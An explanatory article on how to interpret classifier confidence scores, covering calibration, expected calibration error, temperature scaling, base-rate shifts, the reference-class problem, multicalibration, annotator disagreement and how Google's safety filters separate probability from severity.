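# When users misread a model's confidence score as a measured quantity

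## What is a confidence score, and what would make it a measurement?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a machine-learning model attaches to a prediction. Classifiers produce these scores when they sort images, medical records or messages into categories, and people use the scores to decide which cases to inspect, block or let through. For example, a content moderator at a messaging company might see "0.92" beside a message flagged by a safety filter, a classifier that judges whether text or images break a content policy. The figure looks like an instrument reading, and the moderator may well take it to mean that the message has a 92% chance of breaking the rules.

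A moderator may read a score of 0.92 as a 92% chance that a message breaks the rules, and sometimes that is correct. But the score may not match the actual frequency; perhaps only 60% of messages scored 0.92 break the rules. Even if the score does match, the moderator may mistake it for something else, such as how harmful the message is. Or the moderator may understand the score and still decide badly, for instance by deleting messages where a wrong deletion does more damage than a missed violation. A developer can rescale inaccurate scores, but rescaling won't fix a confusing display or a bad rule about when to delete.

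### How a model produces the number

The last layer of a neural network produces raw numbers called logits, which can take any value, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no question, a formula called the sigmoid function squeezes a logit z into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the filter gives the message a logit of 2.44, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.44)), or about 0.92. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of −2.44 gives 0.08. Doubling the logit to 4.88 raises the score only to 0.992, because the curve flattens as it nears 1.

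With more than two categories, the softmax function does the same job. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the logits are 3 for "harassment", 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "spam", the powers are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and the scores are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The scores are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities must. But the formula guarantees this for any logits, including those of an untrained network, so these properties are no evidence that the scores are probabilities of anything.

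Training gives a better reason to hope that a confidence score matches the true probability. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that this loss is lowest, on average, only when the model's output equals the true probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) adds that this guarantee assumes unlimited data. It can fail with finite data and an imperfect model, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) observes that models trained this way often give uncalibrated probabilities.

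### What a measurement has

The moderator's screen can be compared with a laboratory report that gives the mercury in a sample of industrial water as 0.92 micrograms per litre, give or take 0.05. The report concerns a defined quantity, the concentration of mercury in that sample. Reference materials tie its unit to a common standard, and another laboratory could repeat the procedure. The report also states an uncertainty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which produces the standard vocabulary of measurement, says a result is generally expressed as a value with an uncertainty. A note to its entry on *measurement result* quotes older guidance that a result is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty.

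The moderator's 0.92 meets some of these conditions better than others. Its object is vague until someone specifies which policy the message might break and who decides whether it does. It has no unit, and its natural reference standard is a set of cases whose true labels are already known. Repeatability is the easiest condition to meet, since the same model with the same settings will normally return the same number for the same message. But a repeatable score can still be wrong, like the reading on a bathroom scale that is always two kilograms too heavy. The score also usually comes without a stated error.

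Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that a classifier's output is a category, such as a blood group or a type of land cover, and that under the current vocabulary "measurement does not apply to nominal properties". The vocabulary's word for finding out a category is "examination". In these terms, the filter examines the message, the result is the label "unsafe", and the 0.92 is part of the description of how uncertain that label is. Bilson and colleagues propose expressing the uncertainty as the full set of class probabilities. They trace it to errors in the training data, inputs that fit more than one class, the choice of model, its fitted parameters and errors in the new input. Classifiers differ in how many of these sources their probabilities take into account, and a reader can't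 tell from the 0.92 alone which ones it includes.

Metrologists have not settled the terminology. Some publications of the US standards institute NIST use "measurement" for categories too. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) went out for a vote between April and July 2026. It keeps the existing definition of measurement but adds a chapter on examinations, with entries for their uncertainty and calibration.

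The company can measure the share of messages scored around 0.92 that break the policy. Suppose reviewers randomly draw 200 messages scored around 0.92, check each against a written policy, and find that 150 break it. The share is 75%, with a margin of sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way. That figure has an object, a reference, a procedure and an error. If it had been near 92%, the company would have grounds for reading the score as a probability for messages of that kind.

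### Ranking and calibration

Bilson and colleagues use the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale only ranks things. For example, stage III cancer is worse than stage II, but the step from stage I to II need not equal the step from III to IV. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long as another.

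An unchecked confidence score is at best ordinal. If two messages have logits of 2.44 and 1, the sigmoid turns them into scores of 0.92 and 0.73. Dividing both logits by 2 changes the scores to 0.77 and 0.62. A moderator working down the queue would still see the messages in the same order, even though both scores and the gap between them have changed. The ranking is therefore no reason to prefer one set of scores over the other.

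Calibration is what gives the numbers themselves a meaning. In metrology the word denotes a procedure: JCGM defines it as relating an instrument's indications to the values of measurement standards, with uncertainties on both sides. In machine learning it denotes a property, agreement between scores and observed frequencies. A score for "unsafe" is calibrated if, for every value s,

P(unsafe | score = s) = s

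so that of all messages scored 0.8, about 80% turn out to be unsafe. Differences and ratios then mean something: a batch of messages scored 0.9 contains three times as many violations as an equal batch scored 0.3.

The usual way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts predictions into bins by score, computes the share of correct predictions in each bin, and plots that share against the score. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

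Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the bin sizes into account. It is the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which are sorted by score into two bins. The first bin holds 600 predictions with an average score of 0.95, of which 85% are correct. The second holds 400 with an average score of 0.70, of which 68% are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.02, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068. Most of this error comes from the highest scores, which people are least likely to double-check, but the average doesn't show that. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while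 Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of cases and cautioned that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. Small differences between published ECE figures therefore deserve little weight.

Discrimination is how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones, whatever its numerical values. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A filter can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. If 2% of all messages are unsafe, a filter that gives every message a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Discrimination is perfect if a filter scores every unsafe message 0.52 and every safe one 0.51, but its calibration is very poor. This difference also appears among guard models, which are safety filters built on language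 models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest classifiers it tested had less reliable confidence scores than its own model.

### Are modern networks overconfident?

The belief that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated goes back largely to Guo and colleagues. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues tested the much larger networks of the following decade on images and documents, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an old 5-layer design. The larger network was more accurate, but it was overconfident.

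Their explanation is that late in training, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by pushing the scores for those examples closer to 1. In one run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% during this phase, but the loss rose because the scores became less accurate as probabilities. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (constraints that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely) were each associated with poorer calibration, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes.

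They also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, T, chosen to fit labelled cases that the model has not trained on. A T above 1 pulls the scores away from the extremes. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted labels, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest.

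Later work has qualified the diagnosis. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest, notably those without the convolutional design of Guo's networks, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported that many recent models were underconfident, and that standard corrections could make this worse. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, also found underconfidence in a still newer generation. One of those models, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, with an ECE of 0.094. An older model was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. Hekler and colleagues see a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but that reading is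 tentative because the comparison covered six architectures.

Their results on altered images matter more for anyone who relies on a recalibrated score. As the researchers blurred and corrupted the photographs, accuracy fell faster than confidence, as it usually does. This narrowed the gap between the two for the underconfident models, so their ECE happened to improve. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images removed the underconfidence that had offset the faster drop in accuracy. For one model under the two most severe levels of corruption, ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular model on the data used to check it.

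*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models are generally well calibrated about the next word after their first training on large bodies of text, and that the later training which turns them into assistants significantly degrades this calibration. So the safest general statement is that scores from modern models are often miscalibrated, and one has to check whether they are too high or too low.

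### Confident of what?

Much of this research studies a different number from the one the moderator needs. Guo and colleagues mostly study confidence in whichever label the model chose, whereas a score for "unsafe" always concerns the same event. If a message scores 0.08 for "unsafe", the filter labels it safe with a confidence of 0.92. A screen that prints "0.92" beside both this message and the flagged one shows the same number for opposite findings.

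The difference also affects what a calibration test can establish. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2025) lists calibration of the top label as a weaker condition than calibration of every class. Suppose a filter has a confidence of 0.90 in its chosen label for each of 1,000 messages. It labels 900 safe and is right about 846 of them, and it labels 100 unsafe and is right about 54. It is right 900 times out of 1,000, as its confidence implies, so a test of top-label calibration would find no fault. But the moderator sees only the 100 flagged messages, and only 54 of those break the policy.

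### Base rates and thresholds

A filter flags, blocks or escalates a case when the case's score reaches a threshold. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of positive cases in the whole population.

Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.9 catches 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The developer tests it on 10,000 messages, of which 2,000 are unsafe. The filter flags 1,800 of the unsafe messages and 160 of the safe ones, so the PPV is 1,800 / 1,960, or 92%. The company then runs the same filter on live traffic, where 1% of messages are unsafe. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 90 unsafe ones and 198 safe ones, so the PPV is 90 / 288, or 31%.

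The scores shift in the same way. Suppose 0.92 was calibrated on the test set, where the base rate was 20%. In odds, 0.92 is 11.5 to 1 and the base rate is 0.25 to 1, so the content of the message multiplied the odds by 46. In live traffic the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 46 gives 0.46 to 1, or a probability of 32%. This calculation assumes that unsafe messages look the same in both settings, and that safe ones do too. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* that softmax scores mix the evidence in the input with the class frequencies of the training data, which biases the scores when those frequencies change.

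The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong deletion does four times as much harm as a missed violation, deleting makes sense only when the probability of a violation exceeds 0.8. If a missed threat of violence does nine times as much harm as a needless review, sending the message for review is worthwhile from 0.1 upwards. The calculation requires a calibrated probability and a separate estimate of severity (how bad the harm would be if the case were positive), because the score doesn't measure severity.

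### The main misreadings

Even a well-calibrated 0.92 is easy to take for something it is not:

- As severity: a mild insult can correctly score 0.92 for "breaks the policy" while a veiled death threat scores 0.40.
- As the system's overall accuracy: the classifier in the ECE example was right 78% of the time, though its scores averaged 0.95 in one bin and 0.70 in the other.
- As comparable across models or versions: halving the logits turns 0.92 into 0.77 for the same message in the same place in the queue.
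- As certainty once it passes a threshold: of 100 messages with a calibrated score of 0.92, about eight are innocent, and an automatic block removes those too.
- As the chance for this very case: calibration describes groups of cases, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues show two images with top scores of 1.0 and 0.998, the second of which the model got so wrong that the true label ranked 27th.

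## Does calibration turn a score into the chance for one case?

Calibration alone does not give the chance that a particular message is harmful. A moderator who knows only the message's score can reasonably estimate that chance from the share of harmful messages among all those with the same score. But the message also belongs to other groups with different shares of harmful messages, and a second filter that is just as well calibrated can give it a very different score.

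### Two filters and one message

Suppose a company has 1,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. Filter A gives every message a score of 0.20. Filter B gives 200 messages a score of 0.80, and 160 of those are harmful. It gives the other 800 a score of 0.05, and 40 of those are harmful. Both filters are perfectly calibrated, because the share of harmful messages at each score equals the score. Yet the 200 messages that B scores at 0.80 each get 0.20 from A.

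A calibration test can't determine which number is right for one of these messages. If one harmful and one harmless message from the group that B scores 0.80 swapped their true labels, the group would still contain 160 harmful messages out of 200. B would pass exactly as before, because the test only counts how many messages in each group are harmful. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration tells you how many events will occur "without telling you which ones".

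Filter B is still better. If a harmful message counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the average squared difference between score and outcome is 0.16 for A and 0.07 for B. But this doesn't prove that 0.80 is the message's own chance of being harmful. A third filter that scored all 200 harmful messages 1 and the rest 0 would also be perfectly calibrated, with no error. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the same example with weather forecasters. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated. A forecaster with a crystal ball, who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, is calibrated too.

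Filter A's score of 0.20 is the average of B's scores, (200 × 0.80 + 800 × 0.05) / 1,000. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk the same way, as the average of its members' individual risks, and adds that the individual risks need not be observable. The average doesn't show how much the individual risks vary. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the error that arises when cases with the same score have different underlying probabilities, and it constructs classifiers that are accurate and calibrated but have a high grouping loss. Grouping loss accounts for the whole difference in squared error between A and B, 0.09.

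### The reference-class problem

If A and B are both right about their groups, someone has to decide which group matters for this message. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Dawid's example is the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, among those who smoke, or among those who smoke and exercise. Each group gives a different rate. Adding details shrinks the group until only Sam is left, with no natural place to stop. Dawid considers whether the rate might settle before then, at a "deep" risk that takes in everything relevant about Sam, but finds no clear reason to expect this and little evidence that it happens.

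Some groups overlap without either containing the other. In another of Dawid's examples, a student named Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate his chance of failing from the share of all his exams that he fails, say 10%, or from the share of all students who fail statistics, say 40%. Both are sound frequencies, but neither uses everything known about Karl and the exam.

The problem also arises in medicine. The actress Angelina Jolie, explaining her decision to have a preventive double mastectomy, wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who also grouped women by family history, for example, could have given her a different number without making a mistake.

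Dawid also considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for each day, and asks what tests those forecasts should pass. The weakest test compares the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. A stricter one does this separately for each forecast value, which is the usual meaning of calibration. A still stricter test makes the comparison on a subset of days, such as every second day. If it rains on alternate days, a forecaster who always says 50% passes the first two tests but fails this one. The strictest test allows any subset that the forecaster could have picked in advance from the available information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

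Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this last test for every such subset, their forecasts must converge as the days go on. This comes close to giving each day its own probability. But the result holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of days and still pass. No method is guaranteed to produce such forecasts. The probabilities also depend on the information used, so a forecaster who also knows the wind speed will converge on different ones.

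Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. He would not ban the phrase, but he thinks anyone who uses it should say what they mean by it. He himself states the odds at which he would bet on the case, given all he knows, and lets others judge his numbers by how well his many past forecasts matched events. He also sees value in deliberately using less information, because a forecast based on a few characteristics is less specific to the individual but can be checked against more comparable cases.

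Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". He treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to some of its features and turns those into a number. On this view, Jolie was right to call 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the doctors' method. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, and the user should choose one that is calibrated on the sets that matter for the decision.

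Höltgen also proves that if predictions are calibrated within each set of cases with equal stakes, the total benefit or harm they imply equals the total that occurs. Calibration across cases with different stakes does not guarantee this. Suppose 100 messages have a score of 0.5, of which 50 look like insults and 50 look like threats, and that missing a real insult does 1 unit of harm and missing a real threat does 10. If the moderator lets them all through, the scores imply 25 real insults and 25 real threats, and so 275 units of harm. If 10 of the insults and 40 of the threats are real, the filter is still calibrated, because 50 of the 100 messages are harmful, but the actual harm is 410 units. Höltgen's result justifies a policy applied to many cases. For someone who faces only one or a few grave decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment, he concedes that it is too much to assume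 that the predictions will be calibrated on so small a set.

So a message has a probability only once someone specifies the information it is based on. The probability is 0.20 given only that the message comes from this batch, and 0.80 given what Filter B detects. A moderator with both scores should use B's, because B divides A's single group into two with different probabilities. This rule doesn't apply when neither filter subdivides the other's groups.

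### Finer groups and multicalibration

One response to the problem is to require calibration in many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced this idea, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, out of concern about discrimination. Suppose most people in a disadvantaged community are unlikely to repay a loan, and a bank's model scores everyone there at the community's average repayment rate. The model is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it harms the members who would have repaid. Filter A treats messages in the same way.

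A model is multicalibrated if, for every group S in a chosen collection and every score v,

|P(positive | score = v, case in S) − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. (The formal definition also allows a few exceptions.) The groups may overlap. If the collection includes the 200 messages that B scores 0.80, Filter A fails, because its score for them is 0.20 and 80% are harmful.

The collection can't include every possible group. Some groups contain a single message, and one consists of exactly the messages that turn out to be harmful, so a model calibrated on every group would have to predict perfectly, which no small sample of labelled cases makes possible. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to fairly large groups that a simple enough rule can pick out from the available data. In their example, a city gets a forecast of 80% for each of ten days, and it rains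 on eight. Nobody could have told the two sunny days from the rainy ones beforehand. Similarly, a harmless message with a score of 0.80 isn't evidence that the filter made a mistake.

Their algorithm looks for a group and a score range where the average score is wrong, shifts those scores, and repeats until it finds no large error. The resulting model is at least as accurate as the original. However, two models can both be multicalibrated for a long list of groups and still give many individuals different scores.

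Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to reduce such disagreements. Suppose Filter B relies on a message's words and a new filter, C, on the sender's history. C gives 200 messages a score of 0.60 and 800 a score of 0.10, and is also perfectly calibrated. The two filters divide the same 1,000 messages as follows:

| Filter B | Filter C | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful |
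|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |

The second row contains 70 harmful messages. B implies 80 and C implies 10, so C is badly wrong about this group. Raising C's score there from 0.10 to 0.70 cuts its average squared error on those messages from 0.57 to 0.21. B is wrong about the third row, where it implies 5 harmful messages and there are 30. Roth and colleagues prove that whenever two models disagree substantially about many cases, one can use the disagreement to find a large group on which at least one of them is measurably wrong. Each correction reduces the error, so the process must soon end, with two models that agree about almost every case.

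They guarantee that models will largely agree, but not that the models are right. Data on rainfall alone can't distinguish a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain from one in which God picked the wet days at random before time began. Some disagreement can also remain. If two models agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, someone called Kasey may be in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues can't say what Kasey's true probability is, but because there are few such people, an institution can refer their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. A company with two filters could do the same with the messages on which the filters differ.

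Multicalibration has moved from theory into large-scale use. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say in *MCGrad* that industry had made little use of earlier methods because engineers had to list the groups by hand, the algorithms were slow on large datasets, and the corrections could make a model worse. Their method needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's own score to find where the score is wrong. It repeats this with the corrected scores until the error on held-out data stops falling.

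Meta runs the method on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. In live comparisons on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits a single correction curve to all cases, on 24 of them. Across more than 120 models on another Meta platform, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for 86% and improved log loss, a general measure of predictive accuracy, for 88.7%. Finer calibration tends to improve predictions overall, but it still describes groups of cases, even though the groups are smaller.

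### When the base rate changes

In the earlier example, a calibrated score of 0.92 came to mean only 32% in live traffic, where harmful messages were rarer. A company that knows both base rates can correct any score in the same way. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

The left side is the odds that a message with score s is harmful. The first factor on the right is the strength of the evidence: how much more often harmful messages receive this score than harmless ones do. The second is the prior odds, which are the base rate in the form of odds. If only the base rate changes, the first factor is the same in both populations. Dividing the equation for the new population by the equation for the old one makes it cancel, which leaves

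new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If a score of 0.9 was calibrated where 30% of messages were harmful, the old odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the old prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429. In live traffic, 1% of messages are harmful, so the new prior odds are 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101. The new odds are 9 × 0.0101 / 0.429 = 0.212, which is a probability of 0.212 / 1.212, or about 17.5%. By the same calculation, a score of 0.99 becomes 70%, and a score of 0.5 becomes 2.3%.

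In this case, the correction subtracts 3.75 from every message's logit, so the messages stay in the same order. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it divides logits instead of shifting them. A logit of 0 stays at 0 at any temperature, so a score of 0.5 would remain 0.5 when it should fall to 0.023.

As in the earlier example, this assumes that each score is as common as it used to be, both among harmful messages and among harmless ones. The assumption fails if spammers learn to avoid the words that the filter catches, or if the test set contained ordinary chat while live traffic is full of dark jokes. If harmless messages now receive a score of 0.9 twice as often as in the test, the evidence is half as strong, and the probability is 9.6% instead of 17.5%.

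The company also needs to know the new base rate, and small errors in it matter. If 2% of live messages are harmful rather than 1%, the same score of 0.9 corresponds to a 30% chance of harm. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random messages and find 10 harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected probability could range from about 10% to 28%. Some methods estimate a new base rate without fresh labels, but Zhang and colleagues note that these depend heavily on accurate probability estimates. If reviewers can label enough live messages, recalibrating the scores directly is safer because it doesn't require the assumption.

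### When reviewers disagree about the label

So far we have treated each message as either harmful or not, but in practice reviewers may disagree. Suppose seven out of ten call a message harmful. Developers usually take the majority vote as the correct label and discard the split. The score can then refer to two different events. The right score is 1 if it means the chance that the majority will call the message harmful, and 0.7 if it means the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer will. A score of 0.95 is nearly right for the first event but much too high for the second.

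*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating against the majority vote can make a model a worse guide to what individual annotators think. One experiment used an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. Two clusters had clear labels, while in the middle one 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. Temperature scaling on majority votes reduced ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those votes, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' opinions.

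This happens because the majority label in the middle cluster is always the same. The model matches that label every time, so the fitting procedure pushes its scores there towards 1, when they should be near 0.7. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that temperature scaling fitted to majority-vote labels always makes scores too high, and that the error grows as annotators disagree more.

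They then tested image and language models on data with many human labels per item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 for each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, where people judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The figures below show ECE against randomly drawn human labels for one model on each dataset:

| Calibration method | CIFAR-10H (ResNet-50) | ChaosNLI (RoBERTa-Large) |
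|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Temperature scaling on majority votes | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Temperature scaling on the full spread of labels | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| A more flexible method on the full spread of labels | 1.25% | 2.57% |

The choice of target mattered more than the flexibility of the method. When Tao and colleagues fitted a flexible method to majority votes, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling. When they fitted the same method to the full spread of labels, it reduced ECE by 55% to 87% relative to ordinary temperature scaling, across four datasets with two models each. The evidence from the two datasets of skin conditions is weaker because the researchers simulated the disagreement in the labels. On the other two datasets, which had real human labels, the reduction was 71% to 84%.

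A developer can get most of this benefit with one randomly chosen reviewer's label per item. This worked about as well as using the full spread of labels, because across thousands of items the individual labels reproduce the disagreement that a majority vote removes. Even without individual labels, Tao and colleagues reduced ECE by 9% to 77% by assuming that reviewers' disagreement roughly matches the model's uncertainty.

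The right target depends on how the company decides what breaks the policy. The score should predict the panel's vote if a panel votes on every appeal, or a single reviewer's decision if one reviewer decides. What counts as an error also depends on the standard. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed annotators' mistakes against a shared consensus label and then against each annotator's own evaluation of their answers. Ambiguity was associated with more errors on the first standard but with about a third lower odds of an error on the second. Annotators seem to have found their own answers to ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

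### When the user has an opinion too

A moderator forms an impression of a message before looking at its score, which creates a further difficulty. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a perfectly calibrated score can still leave a rational user unable to make the best decisions. By "rational" they mean only that a user who would delete a message at one level of suspicion and one score would also delete it if either were higher. They call such a policy monotone.

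An example shows how this can fail. Suppose a moderator sorts 500 messages by first impression into "suspicious" and "not suspicious", and the filter gives each message a score of 0.4 or 0.6:

| First impression | Score | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not suspicious | 0.4 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Suspicious | 0.4 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Not suspicious | 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
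| Suspicious | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The filter is calibrated, since 120 of the 300 messages with a score of 0.4 are harmful, as are 120 of the 200 with a score of 0.6. The moderator's impressions are also informative. Of the messages the moderator finds suspicious, 60% are harmful, compared with 40% of the others. But when a message scores 0.6 and the moderator finds it suspicious, it is usually harmless. Perhaps the filter and the moderator both flag messages with swear words, which are often song lyrics, while each also catches real threats that the other misses.

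If a wrong deletion and a missed violation do equal harm, the best policy deletes the messages in the two middle rows and leads to 120 errors. No monotone policy allows this, because a moderator who deletes suspicious messages scored 0.4 must also delete suspicious messages scored 0.6. The best monotone policy deletes everything except the first row and leads to 140 errors. The filter's scores are wrong within each of the moderator's impressions, although they are right on average across them.

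Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further property, human-alignment: the share of positive cases must never fall when the score, the user's own confidence, or both go up. If this holds exactly, some monotone policy is the best possible, and if it holds approximately, some monotone policy comes close. One way to achieve it is to multicalibrate the score, using the user's levels of confidence as the groups. In the example, the filter would show 0.2 or 0.8 for messages that the moderator finds unsuspicious, and 0.8 or 0.4 for the others. The moderator could then delete everything above 0.5 and make only 120 errors. The system would have to record the moderator's impression before showing a score, which few current systems do.

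They looked for signs of the problem in existing data, in which 471 Americans made 15,063 judgements on four tasks, before and after seeing a classifier's advice. People did better with advice than without it on all four tasks, but they did better than the classifier alone on only one, identifying the city in a photograph. On that task, the scores were almost perfectly aligned with people's confidence. Alignment was worst on a task about people's incomes. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers asked readers to treat the comparison with caution.

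*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the groups with better alignment.

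This difference is hard to attribute to alignment alone, because the groups saw different evidence. A second comparison avoids that problem by keeping the card selection method from the set-up with the worst alignment and multicalibrating the AI's scores using data from 302 other players. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the best colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong. The researchers expect finer corrections or more data to help more.

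Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a score. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider a user who makes many decisions and learns the right answer after each one. Without alignment, the user may have to learn what to do for each combination of their own confidence and the model's score, which means 300 combinations if there are three levels of confidence and 100 possible scores. With perfect alignment, the user needs to learn only three thresholds, one for each level of confidence. They prove that the losses during learning then no longer grow with the number of possible scores. They also ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and from an earlier study of people who received AI advice. Even where alignment was only approximate, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could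 do better than one that didn't. These learners were simulated, and people may not learn in the same way.

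## Is a safety filter's score a probability, and of what?

Several companies describe their safety filters' scores as probabilities, but the scores refer to different events. One filter estimates the probability that content is unsafe, and another estimates the probability that a reader would find it toxic. A guard model's score is, strictly speaking, the probability that the model's next word is "unsafe". A company has to know which event a score refers to before it can test whether the score is calibrated.

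### Likely harm and severe harm

Developers who build on Google's Gemini models can switch on filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. *Safety settings*, Google's guide to these filters, explains that they rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. They block content based on that probability, regardless of how severe the harm would be.

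Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, although a reader might find the second more severe. A filter set to block only "high" content could therefore stop the punch and let the slashing through. A developer who took "high" to mean "very harmful" would expect the opposite. (These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but Google always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children.)

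Google's cloud service for businesses returns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the probability score reflects how likely the content is to be harmful, and the severity score reflects how harmful it might be. One sample output shows a blocked response with a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium) for dangerous content. For hate speech, the same response has a probability of 0.11 (negligible) and a severity of 0.28 (low).

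The effect of the hate speech scores depends on where the developer sets up the filter. Through the programming interface, the default method uses both probability and severity, so a filter set to block "low and above" would block this response for hate speech because of its severity. In the web console, the filter uses only probability, so even the strictest setting would not block the response for hate speech. Two teams in one company could therefore choose what looks like the same setting and block different content.

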